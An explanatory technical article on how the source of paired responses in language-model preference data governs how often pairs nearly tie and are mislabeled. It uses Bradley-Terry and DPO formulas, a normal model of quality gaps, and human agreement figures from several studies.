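# How the choice of response pairs sets the share of hard-to-judge preference comparisons

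## What is a preference comparison, and what makes one hard to judge?

A preference comparison is a judgement about which of two responses to the same prompt is better. Developers of language models typically collect tens or hundreds of thousands of these judgements at a time and use them to adjust a model after it has learned to write fluent text. The two responses and the label marking the better one make up a preference pair. The judge who supplies the label may be a paid annotator, a language model with grading instructions, or a scoring model built from earlier comparisons. Comparisons are popular mostly because they are cheap. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) points out that people's relative judgements are often easier to collect than expert-written answers.

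Someone also has to choose where the two responses come from, and that choice affects how often they differ enough in quality for the judge to do much better than guessing.

### From two responses to a training signal

Summarising Reddit posts is a well-documented case. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) had language models write short summaries of posts (the "TL;DR", for "too long; didn't read"), showed hired labelers two summaries of the same post, and asked which was better. They released 64,832 of these comparisons. They used the labels to train a reward model, which takes a post and a summary and returns a numerical score. Then they used reinforcement learning to tune the summariser towards high scores, with a penalty for drifting too far from its starting point.

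Going from "this one won" to a numerical score takes a statistical assumption. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952:

$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,A) - r(x,B)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $A$ and $B$ are the two responses, $r(x,A)$ is the reward of $A$ (a number that measures how well $A$ answers $x$), and $P(A \succ B \mid x)$ is the probability that a judge picks $A$ over $B$. The sigmoid function $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability. Only the difference between the rewards matters, so adding ten points to both doesn't change the probability.

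The quality gap is the true difference in quality between two responses, measured in log-odds of winning. A gap of 0 gives each response a 50% chance of winning, while gaps of 1, 2 and 3 give the better response a 73%, 88% and 95% chance. A near-tie is a pair whose gap is so small that competent judges split almost evenly. Training a reward model means finding scores that make the observed labels probable. The difference between the trained model's scores for the two responses is the reward margin, which is an imperfect estimate of the quality gap.

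Direct preference optimization (DPO), the method of Rafailov and colleagues, skips the separate reward model and trains the language model on the pairs directly, by minimising this loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log \sigma\Big(\beta\,\big[h_\theta(x_i,w_i) - h_\theta(x_i,l_i)\big]\Big), \qquad h_\theta(x,y) = \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$$

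The sum runs over the $N$ pairs in the dataset. In pair $i$, $x_i$ is the prompt, $w_i$ is the response labeled the winner, and $l_i$ is the one labeled the loser. $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the model in training, with parameters $\theta$, writes $y$ in reply to $x$. $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the same probability under a frozen reference model, normally the model that training started from. $h_\theta(x,y)$ is positive when $y$ is more likely under the model in training than under the reference, and negative when it is less likely. The constant $\beta$ sets how strongly the method keeps the model close to the reference.

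The formula follows from the aim of maximizing reward with a penalty for moving away from the reference model. The best possible model under that aim gives each response a probability proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$. Solving for the reward gives $\beta\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels in the difference between the two responses' rewards, so the sigmoid contains a reward margin computed from the language model itself.

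Neither method accounts for how close a comparison was. The loss on a single pair keeps falling as the margin in favour of the labelled winner grows, even if the two responses were nearly tied. (Some extensions of Bradley-Terry add a third outcome for ties.) DPO also gives the most weight to pairs that the model currently ranks opposite to the label, which is sensible when the model is wrong but amplifies the error when the label is wrong.

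### Where the two responses come from

In an on-policy pair, both responses are sampled from the model being trained, such as two summaries of the same post. Direct Preference Optimization outlines a method that starts this way, with both responses drawn from the reference model, though it notes that in practice people would like to reuse public datasets. A cross-model pair contains responses from two different models, such as a small one and a large one. In a constructed pair, someone deliberately makes one response better or worse, and the label follows from that change. For example, they might change the poster's age from 20 to 50 in a good summary and label the original as the winner.

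Real datasets mix several kinds of pairs. The first TL;DR reward model was trained on 5,386 pairs of summaries from the same model and 5,404 pairs that compared a summary from that model with the one written by the Reddit poster. Later batches added pairs from different models, including 1,383 between a model with 1.3 billion parameters and one with 6.7 billion. Stiennon and colleagues write that they had no systematic plan for which models to sample from and chose what seemed best at the time.

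Two runs of one model on the same prompt give different responses only because the model samples its output at random. A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, and at each step it computes a raw score for every possible next token. It divides these scores by the sampling temperature $T$ before converting them to probabilities. Suppose there are only two possible tokens and their scores are one point apart. The model picks the higher-scoring token 88% of the time at $T=0.5$, 73% at $T=1$, and 62% at $T=2$. At $T=0$ it always picks the higher-scoring token, so two runs give the same text and there is nothing to compare.

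### Three kinds of hard pair

Judges can split down the middle for quite different reasons, and it helps to keep these apart.

Some pairs are near-copies. *Beyond the Binary* (Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of "Paris is the capital" and "The capital is Paris" as responses to a question about the capital of France. The quality gap is about zero, and so is the text distance, meaning how much the two responses differ as text, whether or not one is better. A forced choice between them provides very little information. In the same paper, three annotators classed 26 pairs as paraphrases in a small sample of 150 pairs from six public datasets.

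Other pairs are equal alternatives, which match in quality but share almost no wording, such as two correct proofs by different routes that the square root of 2 is irrational. A judge may compare them carefully and still have no preference. Text distance is therefore a poor stand-in for the quality gap. It can also be small when the quality gap is large, since "Paris" and "London" differ by one word and no competent judge would hesitate between them. But text distance can be computed without asking anyone to judge the responses. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (Shen, Sharma and Qin, 2024) computes it by turning each response into a vector with a sentence-embedding model and measuring the angle between the two vectors.

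Other pairs are contested, meaning that individual judges have firm views that conflict. An example is a prompt asking for the best season of the year, with fall as one response and summer as the other. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) separates these pairs from ordinary ties by using each annotator's own answer. In MultiPref, one of its two datasets, four annotators judged every pair and could call a tie or say whether the winner was slightly or significantly better. In HelpSteer2, annotators scored each response from 1 to 5, and the paper used the difference between the two scores as the annotator's preference. After setting aside cases where every annotator was indifferent or nearly so, the paper still found diverging preferences in 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs. In 11% and 15% of all pairs, respectively, some annotators significantly preferred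 one response while others significantly preferred the other.

They then read samples of the diverging pairs to find out why. Length was the most frequent cause, at 38% in MultiPref and 44% in HelpSteer2: some people want the long answer. Errors in the responses, which annotators may miss or weigh differently, came up in 14% and 24%. (A pair could have several causes, so the shares do not sum to 100%.)

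An even vote reflects opposing preferences only when the pair is contested. Half the judges would then be unhappy whichever answer was chosen, and a developer might reasonably want to know that. When the two responses are near-copies or equal alternatives, an even vote means that the judges don't much mind which is chosen. Bradley-Terry gives a gap of zero in all three cases. A tally of forced choices doesn't distinguish them either, since 11 votes to 11 could come from 22 indifferent judges or from two opposed groups of 11. Asking the same judges again could help, because indifferent judges would change their pick about half the time, while those with a firm view would mostly repeat it. The survey *Beyond Consensus* (2026) uses a related distinction between random and systematic variation among annotators, and treats it as determining whether there is any structure for a model to learn.

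### What "mislabel" can mean

In *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Gooding and Mansoor (2023) picked out two TL;DR comparisons with 22 votes each. Most comparisons in the data went to one labeler, but each labeler also got some questions from a shared calibration pool. The heavily voted pairs probably come from that pool.

In one comparison, the post is about a road trip across the United States. In one summary, the poster asks whether to revisit places from childhood or go somewhere new. In the other, the poster first asks about the best route and then asks the same question. The vote was 11 to 11. In the other comparison, the poster is seeing a married man who still lives with his wife. One summary is choppy, has a muddled sentence about what friends see, and ends in a plea for help. The other summary explains in a single sentence that the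 man is separated but still shares a home with his wife, and that the poster's friends do not support her. This second summary won 22 to 0. Gooding and Mansoor, who later trained reward models on pairs with different levels of agreement, attribute the contrast to the "quality differential", their term for the quality gap.

A mislabel is a label that goes against what most competent judges would choose. For the married-man pair, a label in favour of the choppy summary is a mislabel. For the road-trip pair, there is no majority among the 22, so neither label is wrong, and a dataset that keeps one vote per comparison will contain one of the two more or less at random. Perhaps a thousand votes would reveal a 52% majority for one summary. The other 48% of labels would then count as mislabels, but it would be odd to blame the people who gave them.

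Another way to define a bad label is by how it came about. Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank (2025), in *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, reserve "annotation error" for labels that people give for invalid reasons, such as sloppiness, misread instructions or a fault in the interface. This distinction is real, but it isn't visible in the labels on a near-tie. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) models a committed annotator as picking $A$ with the ideal probability for that pair, and a careless one as picking at random. The two annotators behave identically when the ideal probability is one half.

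*Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu, 2026) quantifies how hard it is to tell whether a label has been reversed. Suppose an analyst knows the true quality gap $d$, sees one label, and starts out thinking it equally likely that the annotator reported the true preference or its reverse. The analyst's lowest possible probability of error is $1/(1+e^{|d|})$. This is about 5% at a gap of 3 and one half at a tie, where the label carries no information about whether it was reversed. Finding every reversed label among $n$ pairs requires gaps of the order of $\log n$ on all of them. For a dataset the size of TL;DR, $\log n$ is about 11, or odds of roughly 65,000 to one on each pair. No real collection of summaries has gaps that large on every pair.

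Labels can also favor the worse response without anyone being careless. In a simulation, *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) starts from known rewards and draws 300,000 labels from the Bradley-Terry model. Of these, 33.6% differed from the noiseless labels, which is the rate expected if every pair had a reward gap of about 0.7. A judge who followed the Bradley-Terry model exactly would produce the same rate. The rate depends on how far apart the simulated rewards were, so it is not an estimate of the error rate in real data.

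Contested pairs pose a different problem for the majority definition. If 60% of people prefer the short answer and 40% the long one, the definition counts every vote for the long answer as a mislabel, even though those voters reported their own taste correctly. Zhang and colleagues found that factors such as verbosity, complexity and underspecified prompts influenced more than 75% of the disagreements they studied. The term "mislabel" is safest when competent judges want the same quality and one response has more of it.

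### Estimating a gap that nobody observes

Nobody can observe the quality gap between two responses directly. Rafailov and colleagues say that the reward behind people's preferences is latent and that they have no access to it. Researchers therefore estimate the gap, mainly from repeated votes or reward margins.

Votes are the more direct evidence, but they are expensive and imprecise. If the 22 votes on the road-trip pair were independent, a standard 95% interval for the true share runs from about 31% to 69%, which corresponds to a quality gap between −0.8 and 0.8. For the unanimous pair, the gap is at least about 1.7, and the votes set no upper limit. Telling a 55–45 pair from an even one takes several hundred votes. Even a few extra votes help, though. When Stiennon and colleagues took the most common answer of three labelers instead of one labeler's answer, agreement with the researchers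 rose from 72% to 77%. They still usually collected one label per comparison so that they could cover more comparisons.

Reward margins are easy to compute once a reward model exists. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, needed tied pairs from the TL;DR data and had no obvious way to identify them. So they ran DPO on the whole training set, computed the margin of every pair, and took the pair with the smallest margin for each prompt, about 14,000 in all. This is somewhat circular, because the margins come from a model fitted to the same labels that are in doubt. A pair's margin also depends on how noisy the training data is. When Shen and colleagues randomly flipped a growing share of training labels, the reward models' predicted probabilities moved towards 0.5, so noisier data gives the same pair a smaller margin.

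Reward margins can also overstate how clear a preference is. Zhang and colleagues ran Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, a strong public reward model at the time, on MultiPref. On pairs where no annotator rejected the majority's choice, the model gave the response it scored higher an average winning probability of 0.84. On pairs that most annotators called a tie, the average was still 0.76. Counting near-ties by small reward margins will therefore probably miss many pairs that people consider tied.

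## How does the source of two responses determine how often they nearly tie?

Two quantities are enough to predict how often two responses will be close in quality. The first is how much the quality of a model's responses to the same prompt varies. The second, which applies only if the responses come from two models, is how much the models differ in average quality.

### A normal model of the gap

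Suppose a model answers the same prompt many times, and the quality of its responses, measured in log-odds, is normally distributed with standard deviation $s$. A response one standard deviation above the average beats an average response 62% of the time if $s = 0.5$ and 73% of the time if $s = 1$.

Now take two of these responses at random. Both come from the same distribution, so the average gap is zero. The draws are independent, so their variances add up, and the gap has variance $s^2 + s^2 = 2s^2$. If the responses come from two models with spreads $s_1$ and $s_2$, and the first model is better by $d$ on average, the gap $D$ follows

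$$D \sim N(d,\ \tau^2), \qquad \tau^2 = s_1^2 + s_2^2 .$$

*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) uses the same model for two responses from one language model. It adds a parameter $\beta$ for how strongly annotators react to a given difference in quality, and only the product of $\beta$ and the spread affects the labels. So $s$, measured in log-odds, depends on the judges as well as the source, and is larger for the same set of responses when the judges are more discerning.

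To count near-ties, we need a cut-off. Call a pair a near-tie if judges split no wider than 60:40. A 60:40 split corresponds to a gap of $\ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.405$, so the share of near-ties is the probability that $D$ lies between −0.405 and 0.405:

$$P(\text{near-tie}) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{0.405 - d}{\tau}\right) - \Phi\!\left(\frac{-0.405 - d}{\tau}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal.

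The share of mislabels also follows from the distribution of the gap. Under Bradley-Terry, one judge picks the worse response with probability $1/(1+e^{|D|})$, and averaging this over all gaps gives

$$P(\text{mislabel}) = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} \frac{1}{1+e^{|t|}}\cdot\frac{1}{\tau}\,\varphi\!\left(\frac{t-d}{\tau}\right)dt ,$$

where $\varphi$ is the standard normal density. The integral has no simple closed form, but it is easy to evaluate numerically.

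### Three worked cases

When both responses come from one model whose spread is 0.5, the gap between them has standard deviation $\sqrt{0.5} = 0.707$. The cut-off is then $0.405/0.707 = 0.573$ standard deviations from the centre, and a normal variable falls that close to its mean 43% of the time.

If the model's spread is 1 instead, the gap has a standard deviation of 1.414 and the cut-off is 0.287 standard deviations from zero, so the share of near-ties drops to 23%.

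The final case is two models that each have a spread of 0.5 but differ by 1.5 on average. The gap again has standard deviation 0.707, but its mean is now 1.5. Near-ties lie between 2.69 and 1.55 standard deviations below the mean, a range with probability $0.061 - 0.004 = 0.057$, or about 6%.

| Source of the pair | Average gap | Standard deviation of gap | Near-ties | Mislabels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
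| One model, $s = 0.5$ | 0 | 0.71 | 43% | 37% |
| One model, $s = 1$ | 0 | 1.41 | 23% | 27% |
| Two models, $s = 0.5$ each | 1.5 | 0.71 | 6% | 20% |

The near-tie figures depend a lot on the cut-off used to define a near tie. With a cut-off of 65:35, they become 62%, 34% and just over 10%. Changing the cut-off doesn't affect the mislabel figures.

Mislabels fall much more slowly than near-ties because judges also mislabel pairs that aren't close. With a gap of 1.5, for example, 18% of judges would pick the worse response. Near-ties account for about half of all mislabels when both responses come from the model with $s = 0.5$, but only about an eighth when they come from the two unequal models, so removing near-ties leaves many wrong labels.

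(Readers who compare these numbers with *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models* will find a discrepancy. For $\beta^2 s^2 = 1$, the paper prints a labelling accuracy of 67.5%, while the table above implies 72.5%. The density formula in the paper has a gap variance of $2s^2$ and also gives 72.5%, so the printed figures seem to have lost the factor of 2.)

### What moves the share, and what doesn't

When two responses come from the same model and their spread $s$ is above about 0.5, the share of near-ties is roughly $0.23/s$, so doubling the spread roughly halves the share.

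The difference in average quality between two models affects the share of near-ties less evenly. When each model has a spread of 0.5, near-ties make up 43% of pairs if the models are equally good on average, 35% if they differ by 0.5, 18% if they differ by 1, and 6% if they differ by 1.5. The first half-point of difference therefore lowers the share by about half as much as the second. Two different models with equal averages and equal spreads produce the same share of near-ties as one model sampled twice, however different their writing is.

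These formulas don't include text distance. Shen and colleagues found that the two responses in a pair are much more alike in HH-RLHF, whose responses come from models of one family, than in UltraFeedback, another public preference dataset, but that alone doesn't show that HH-RLHF has more near-ties. Wording matters only indirectly, because responses from a source that keeps producing near-copies also vary little in quality.

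The formulas assume that the two responses are chosen at random. Picking the best and worst of many samples from the same source produces larger gaps.

### Putting a number on the spread

The values 0.5 and 1 are illustrations. Reading a realistic value off a reward model is harder than it looks, for two reasons.

The spread $s$ has to be measured among responses to the same prompt. Only score differences matter under Bradley-Terry, so training does not determine a constant added to every score for one prompt, as Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) point out in *Poolwise*. A histogram of scores pooled over many prompts mixes these offsets with real differences between responses. Human ratings have the same problem on a smaller scale. In the validation part of HelpSteer, where annotators rated responses for helpfulness from 0 to 4, about 26% of the variation was between prompts, so estimating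 $s$ from the pooled ratings would give a figure about 16% too high.

The scores also need to be in log-odds, and many aren't. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025) had a range of reward models score one-token answers to the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and found that the scale and range of the scores differed strikingly between models. Training on pairs is at least designed to produce scores in log-odds, whereas training to predict ratings is not.

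*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* simulated preference labels for pairs from a single model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, sampled at temperature 1 on 1,000 prompts. It treated a 70-billion-parameter reward model's scores as true log-odds, and 33.6% of the simulated labels were reversed. If every prompt had the same spread, that rate would imply $s \approx 0.65$ and near-ties in about a third of pairs. This estimate is rough because it assumes that the reward model's scale matches that of human judges, and strong reward models can be overconfident on pairs that people call ties.

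### How well does a normal curve fit?

In *Finding the Sweet Spot*, Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025) wanted to choose training pairs by their position in the reward distribution. They took two prompts at random, generated 400 responses to each, scored them with two reward models (ArmoRM and Skywork), and drew approximating normal curves over the histograms. Their appendix treats scores as approximately normal, but they also write that reward scores are often skewed or clustered, and they don't report how closely the curves fit. Two prompts can show little more than that a normal curve is a reasonable first guess.

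*BEACON* (2025), which presents a method for deciding when to stop sampling responses, reports a similar pattern with a different reward model. Scores for a single prompt are commonly close to normally distributed, with a mean and variance that differ between prompts, but some prompts have skewed scores or very low outliers.

*Revisiting scaling laws* has the most detailed check, scoring 8,192 responses to each of four prompts. All four score distributions had a longer tail of bad responses than of good ones (skewness from −0.75 to −0.22). The most lopsided distribution came from a creative-writing prompt and had an excess kurtosis of 1.19, meaning its tails were heavier than a normal curve's.

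When both responses come from one model, the gap $D$ has a symmetric distribution even if the scores are skewed, because swapping the responses turns $D$ into $-D$ and both orders are equally likely. Heavy tails do carry over to $D$, but subtracting two independent scores halves the excess kurtosis, to about 0.6 for the creative-writing prompt. A standard correction for kurtosis (a term of the Edgeworth series) raises the near-tie share from 43% to about 46% at $s = 0.5$, and from 23% to 24% at $s = 1$. Both changes are small compared with the uncertainty about $s$.

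The near-tie share for pairs from two unequal models depends more on the assumption that gaps are normally distributed, because these near-ties come from the tail of the distribution, where the normal curve is least reliable. Suppose that one in ten of the stronger model's responses is no better than the weaker model's usual response. Among pairs that contain one of these poor responses, the near-tie share is again 43%, which raises the overall share from 6% to about 9.5%.

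### Prompts with one right answer

Clustered scores are a much bigger problem for the normal model. *Sample, Don't Search* (2025) plotted reward scores for 1,024 responses to each of nine grade-school maths problems and found two humps for individual prompts, which it fitted with a mixture of two normal curves. The same pattern appeared with all three reward models it used. The paper suggests that Bradley-Terry training may be responsible, because it pushes responses into a preferred group and a rejected group. If so, the humps may partly be a product of the reward model. But we might expect two groups anyway, since most answers to maths problems are either right or wrong.

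If a model solves a problem with probability $p$, two of its answers chosen at random are both right or both wrong with probability $p^2 + (1-p)^2$. If right answers are better than wrong ones by 3 in log-odds, with a spread of only 0.25 within each group, two answers from the same group nearly tie 75% of the time, while a right answer and a wrong one almost never do.

At $p = 0.5$, the two responses come from the same group in half the pairs, and 37% of all pairs are near-ties. The share of near-ties is 61% at $p = 0.9$ and 73% at $p = 0.99$. A normal curve with the same overall variance would give 15% at $p = 0.5$ and 24% at $p = 0.9$, which underestimates near-ties by more than half. The variance is large because a few pairs have very large gaps, even though most pairs have almost none.

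### Prompts that are too easy or too hard

The same arithmetic implies that the share of near-ties depends on how hard the prompt is. If a model always solves a problem or always fails it, the judge has no basis for preferring one of its responses over another. In this simple version, a problem that the model solves 10% of the time yields as many near-ties as one that it solves 90% of the time. Real failures probably vary more in quality than real successes, because an answer with one slip is better than nonsense, so hard prompts should produce somewhat fewer near-ties than easy ones.

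Modrzejewski and Radzikowski found that human raters gave all four responses the same helpfulness rating on 57 of 378 HelpSteer prompts, or about 15%. Some of those responses surely differ in ways that a five-point scale can't capture, but the ratings provide no basis for choosing one pair over another on these prompts.

*Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) examined how query difficulty relates to draws in three datasets from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two anonymous models' answers to their own queries. Users declared a draw in 30–40% of comparisons. GPT-4.1 rated 3,000 of the queries for difficulty and subjectivity from 0 to 5. Draws were 1.37 times as likely on the easiest queries and 1.35 times as likely on the most objective ones, which is consistent with both models finding the one right answer. Draws were not significantly more likely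 on the hardest queries, either because current models rarely fail completely on what users ask or because their failures differ enough for users to prefer one.

A second result fits the normal model less well, because the difference between two models' overall ratings hardly predicted draws. Draws became less likely only in the tenth of comparisons with the largest rating differences, and by just 4–11%. If each model's responses have a spread of 0.5, the normal model predicts a drop of a fifth for an average difference of 0.5, or about 87 points on the Elo scale used in chess and Chatbot Arena. One explanation is that a rating averages over all queries, whereas $d$ applies to a single prompt. A model can owe its high rating to hard programming questions and still be no better than its rival at naming the capital of Peru. The comparison is also loose, because a draw is one user's verdict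 and not a measured 60:40 split. But Tang and colleagues also found that rating systems predicted results slightly better when they ignored draws, which suggests that a draw mostly reflects the query.

An average spread can therefore give a badly wrong estimate of the share of near-ties in a whole dataset. Suppose half the prompts have $s = 0.2$ and half have $s = 1.8$. The average is 1, for which the formula gives 23% near-ties. The actual share is 49%, because near-ties rise to 85% of pairs on the low-spread prompts and fall much less on the high-spread ones. Choosing prompts of middling difficulty for the model may therefore reduce near-ties as much as changing the source of the responses.

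(For very easy prompts, the model may simply write the same text twice. *Revisiting scaling laws* excludes identical pairs and draws new samples where necessary. That removes some exact ties, though not two correct answers that differ by a comma.)

### Judges swayed by length or style

So far the gap in votes has matched the gap in quality. Now suppose all judges prefer long answers, and length varies independently of quality. Judges then add a bonus or penalty for length to each response's quality, so the scores they vote on vary more than quality alone does.

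If one model's responses have a quality spread of 0.5, adding a length bonus with the same spread doubles the variance of the gap that judges respond to, from 0.5 to 1. Close votes fall from 43% of pairs to 31%, but the share of labels that go to the lower-quality response rises slightly, from 37% to 38%. Judges agree more often because they agree about length. A lower share of close votes therefore indicates better data only if the gap comes from differences in quality.

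But when tastes are opposed, as in contested pairs, the bonuses largely cancel in the overall vote and pull it towards 50:50, so a pair with a clear difference in quality can look like a near-tie.

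## How much less do people agree on pairs from one model?

In two studies that report both kinds of pair, people agreed roughly 15 to 20 percentage points less when both responses came from one model. For summaries of Reddit posts, agreement was about 80% when people compared a model's summary with a human-written one and 65% when both summaries came from one model. For answers to general questions, it was about 86% when the answers came from six different models and 67% when they came from one. Neither difference isolates the effect of using a single model, because the other pairs in both studies probably also differed more in quality.

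### Agreement on Reddit summaries

While collecting the TL;DR data, Stiennon and colleagues labeled some comparisons themselves and measured how often two researchers picked the same summary. Agreement was lowest, at about 65%, when both summaries were high-temperature samples from the same model, tuned with reinforcement learning. It was highest, at about 80%, when one summary was a high-temperature sample from a supervised model (one trained only to imitate human-written summaries) and the other was written by the Reddit poster. Two people choosing at random would agree half the time, so agreement was only half as far above chance on the pairs from one model as on the pairs that included the poster's summary.

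The same appendix also reports that researchers agreed 73% of the time, give or take 4 points, when both summaries came from the supervised model with 1.3 billion parameters. So there is no single agreement rate for pairs from one model. The two single-model rates differ by 8 points, about as much as the 7-point gap between this 73% and the 80% for pairs with a human-written summary. The numbers are also imprecise. If the 4 points are one standard error, as in the paper's charts, the 95% interval runs from 65% to 81% and just about includes both of the other rates, which are given without error bars.

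Researchers who discussed a comparison with each other agreed about 95% of the time. Most disagreements may have been oversights that a colleague could point out, or people may have given way because they didn't much mind which summary won. We can't tell which from the agreement rate alone.

One of the paper's examples, which the researchers picked because it was hard, suggests that oversights explain only part of the disagreement. A bride-to-be whose mother left when she was 14 worries about crying while trying on wedding dresses with her future mother-in-law, and about organising her bridal party. One summary mentions both the dresses and the bridal party, but wrongly describes her as unsure whether to try on dresses at all. The other is accurate but covers only the crying. Four labelers chose the broader summary and three chose the accurate one. A judge who noticed all of this would still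 have to decide whether the broader coverage outweighs the error.

### From agreement to error

Agreement rates understate how good the individual labels are, since two judges disagree whenever either one of them slips. Suppose each judge independently picks the better response with probability $p$. They agree if both are right or both are wrong, so the agreement rate $A$ is

$$A = p^2 + (1-p)^2, \qquad\text{which gives}\qquad 1-p = \frac{1-\sqrt{2A-1}}{2}.$$

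Agreement of 65% then means that about 23% of individual labels are wrong, and agreement of 80% means that about 11% are. By this estimate, a label is about twice as likely to be wrong on a pair from the tuned summariser as on a pair with a human-written summary.

The estimate assumes that every pair is equally hard, and we already know that this is false: labelers split 11 to 11 on one TL;DR pair and 22 to 0 on another. Let $e$ be the error rate on a particular pair. It can't exceed one half, because a mislabel is a vote against the majority. Two judges disagree on that pair with probability $2e(1-e)$, and averaging over pairs gives

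$$1 - A = 2\bar e(1-\bar e) - 2\,\mathrm{Var}(e),$$

where $\bar e$ is the average error rate. The variance term lowers disagreement, so judges agree more often than they would if the same errors were spread evenly over all pairs. The simple conversion ignores this and comes out too low.

How far the estimate falls below the true error rate depends on the mix of pairs. In the most extreme mix, people choose at random on 70% of pairs and everyone gets the other 30% right. Agreement is still 65%, but the error rate is 35%. The true error rate for pairs from the tuned summariser therefore lies between 23% and 35%. The same calculation gives a range of 11% to 20% for pairs with a human-written summary. These ranges don't overlap, so if the two agreement rates are accurate, labels on the single-model pairs were wrong more often.

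The normal model of quality gaps gives a figure near the lower end. A spread of about 1.1 in log-odds reproduces 65% agreement, and at that spread 26% of pairs are mislabeled and about a fifth are near-ties.

Stiennon and colleagues left out of these figures any comparison where either judge was indifferent, and they don't report how many there were. Indifference was presumably more common when both summaries came from one model, in which case the exclusion raises measured agreement most for those pairs. If it removed a fifth of them, and judges forced to choose would have picked at random, agreement on all same-model pairs would be 62% instead of 65%.

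### The same questions, answered by one model or by six

The 65% and 80% pairs differ in more than the number of sources. A person wrote one summary in each of the 80% pairs, so the two summaries differed in style and probably in average quality. The tuned summariser was also a different model from the supervised one.

Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, remove some of these differences by holding the questions fixed. They collected two sets of six answers to each of 650 questions. Six different models wrote one answer each for the first set, and Gemini-2.5-Flash wrote all six for the second.

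Twenty graduate students then compared answers to a sample of 50 questions. Two students judged each pair, seeing the answers in opposite orders, and could call a tie. Their verdicts conflicted on 14.5% of the pairs from six models and 33.2% of the pairs from one. In a related test with 20 graduate-level researchers, a comparison took 7.3 minutes on average with six models and 10.4 with one, so the extra disagreement doesn't seem to come from people rushing the harder pairs.

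The students' 33.2% is close to the 35% disagreement on Reddit summaries from the tuned model, but this is partly luck, because the two rates handle ties differently. The students' rate counts a tie against a win as a conflict and two ties as agreement, while the summarisation rate leaves ties out. The simple conversion turns the students' rates into errors of about 21% and 8%, which are only rough equivalents.

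This is the cleanest human comparison of the two kinds of pair, but the pairs differ in more than their source. Feng and colleagues chose six models with clear differences in capability, from Gemini-2.5-Pro down to Llama-3.2-1B, which is small enough to run on a phone. The normal model predicts that these differences, rather than the number of models, reduce near-ties. Answers from six equally capable models would test this prediction. Without them, the 19-point difference shows the effect of replacing one model with a deliberately uneven group.

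Better tests are scarce partly because the data they need is scarce. *Whose Gold?* (2026) notes that few preference datasets have several annotators per item and keep each one's label. The paper tried to compare groups of annotators on PRISM, a dataset of conversations with language models, but couldn't because PRISM assigns one participant to each conversation and no two people rate the same item.

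### Do people disagree with each other or with themselves?

Two students could disagree because they want different things, or because each would answer differently on another day. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of how people want a language model to use what it remembers about them, includes a small test of the second possibility. Ten participants judged the same pairs again after three days, without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same response as before in 68.0% of 75 comparisons.

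People stayed on the same side 73.9% of the time when they had originally called one response "much" better, and 58.6% of the time when they had called it "slightly" better. These percentages imply 34 of 46 comparisons and 17 of 29, so the difference could easily be chance. Overall, people changed sides or moved to a tie on about a third of the pairs, which is as often as different people conflicted on answers from one model. Personal inconsistency could plausibly explain a lot of that disagreement, though the tasks aren't comparable enough to say it explains all of it. Developers can average out inconsistency by collecting more votes, but that won't resolve differences in taste.

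### Does agreement rise with the quality gap?

If the gap is what matters, agreement should also rise among pairs from different systems as the systems get further apart. *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (Hwang, Naik and colleagues, 2026) provides a test with "deep-research" systems, which search the scientific literature and write long reports with citations. Five experts, four with PhDs and one with a master's degree, ranked sets of three reports from a pool of six systems for 200 computer-science questions. Two experts ranked each set.

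The experts agreed on 55.3% of comparisons between the two systems they ranked highest overall, and on 73.1% of comparisons between the top and bottom systems. The gap was wider for the benchmark's automatic scores, which matched the experts 43.4% of the time on the top two systems and 83.7% of the time on the top and bottom ones.

These agreement rates look low partly because the paper counts it as a disagreement when one expert called a tie and the other picked a winner. Giving half credit in such cases raises agreement across all six systems from 55.0% to 82.9%. The simple conversion to error rates doesn't work here because it assumes two possible verdicts, and the experts had three.

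The 18-point rise is also uncertain. Two hundred rankings of three reports yield 600 pairs, or about 40 for each pairing of systems if the draws were even. With 40 pairs in each group, the difference has a standard error of about 11 points. The choice of systems may also exaggerate the rise, because the paper used the experts' own rankings to decide which systems were furthest apart. Agreement on the top two systems was no lower than the average over all six, so the evidence that the gap between systems affects agreement comes mainly from the two systems furthest apart.

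Meta's much larger dataset for Llama 2, a family of language models released in 2023, supports the same conclusion. Annotators chose between responses from two variants of the model and rated how much better their choice was. Meta's helpfulness reward model scored the annotator's choice higher in 80.7% of held-out pairs rated "significantly better", 67.5% of those rated "better", 60.9% of those rated "slightly better" and 54.7% of those rated "negligibly better" or unsure.

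These accuracy rates are for a reward model and can't be converted into human error rates. A match rate of 54.7% could mean that annotators made almost no mistakes and the reward model was poor, or that the reward model always picked the better response and annotators chose the worse one about 45% of the time. Meta said that people also agreed more on the more distinct pairs, but didn't report the agreement rate for each rating.

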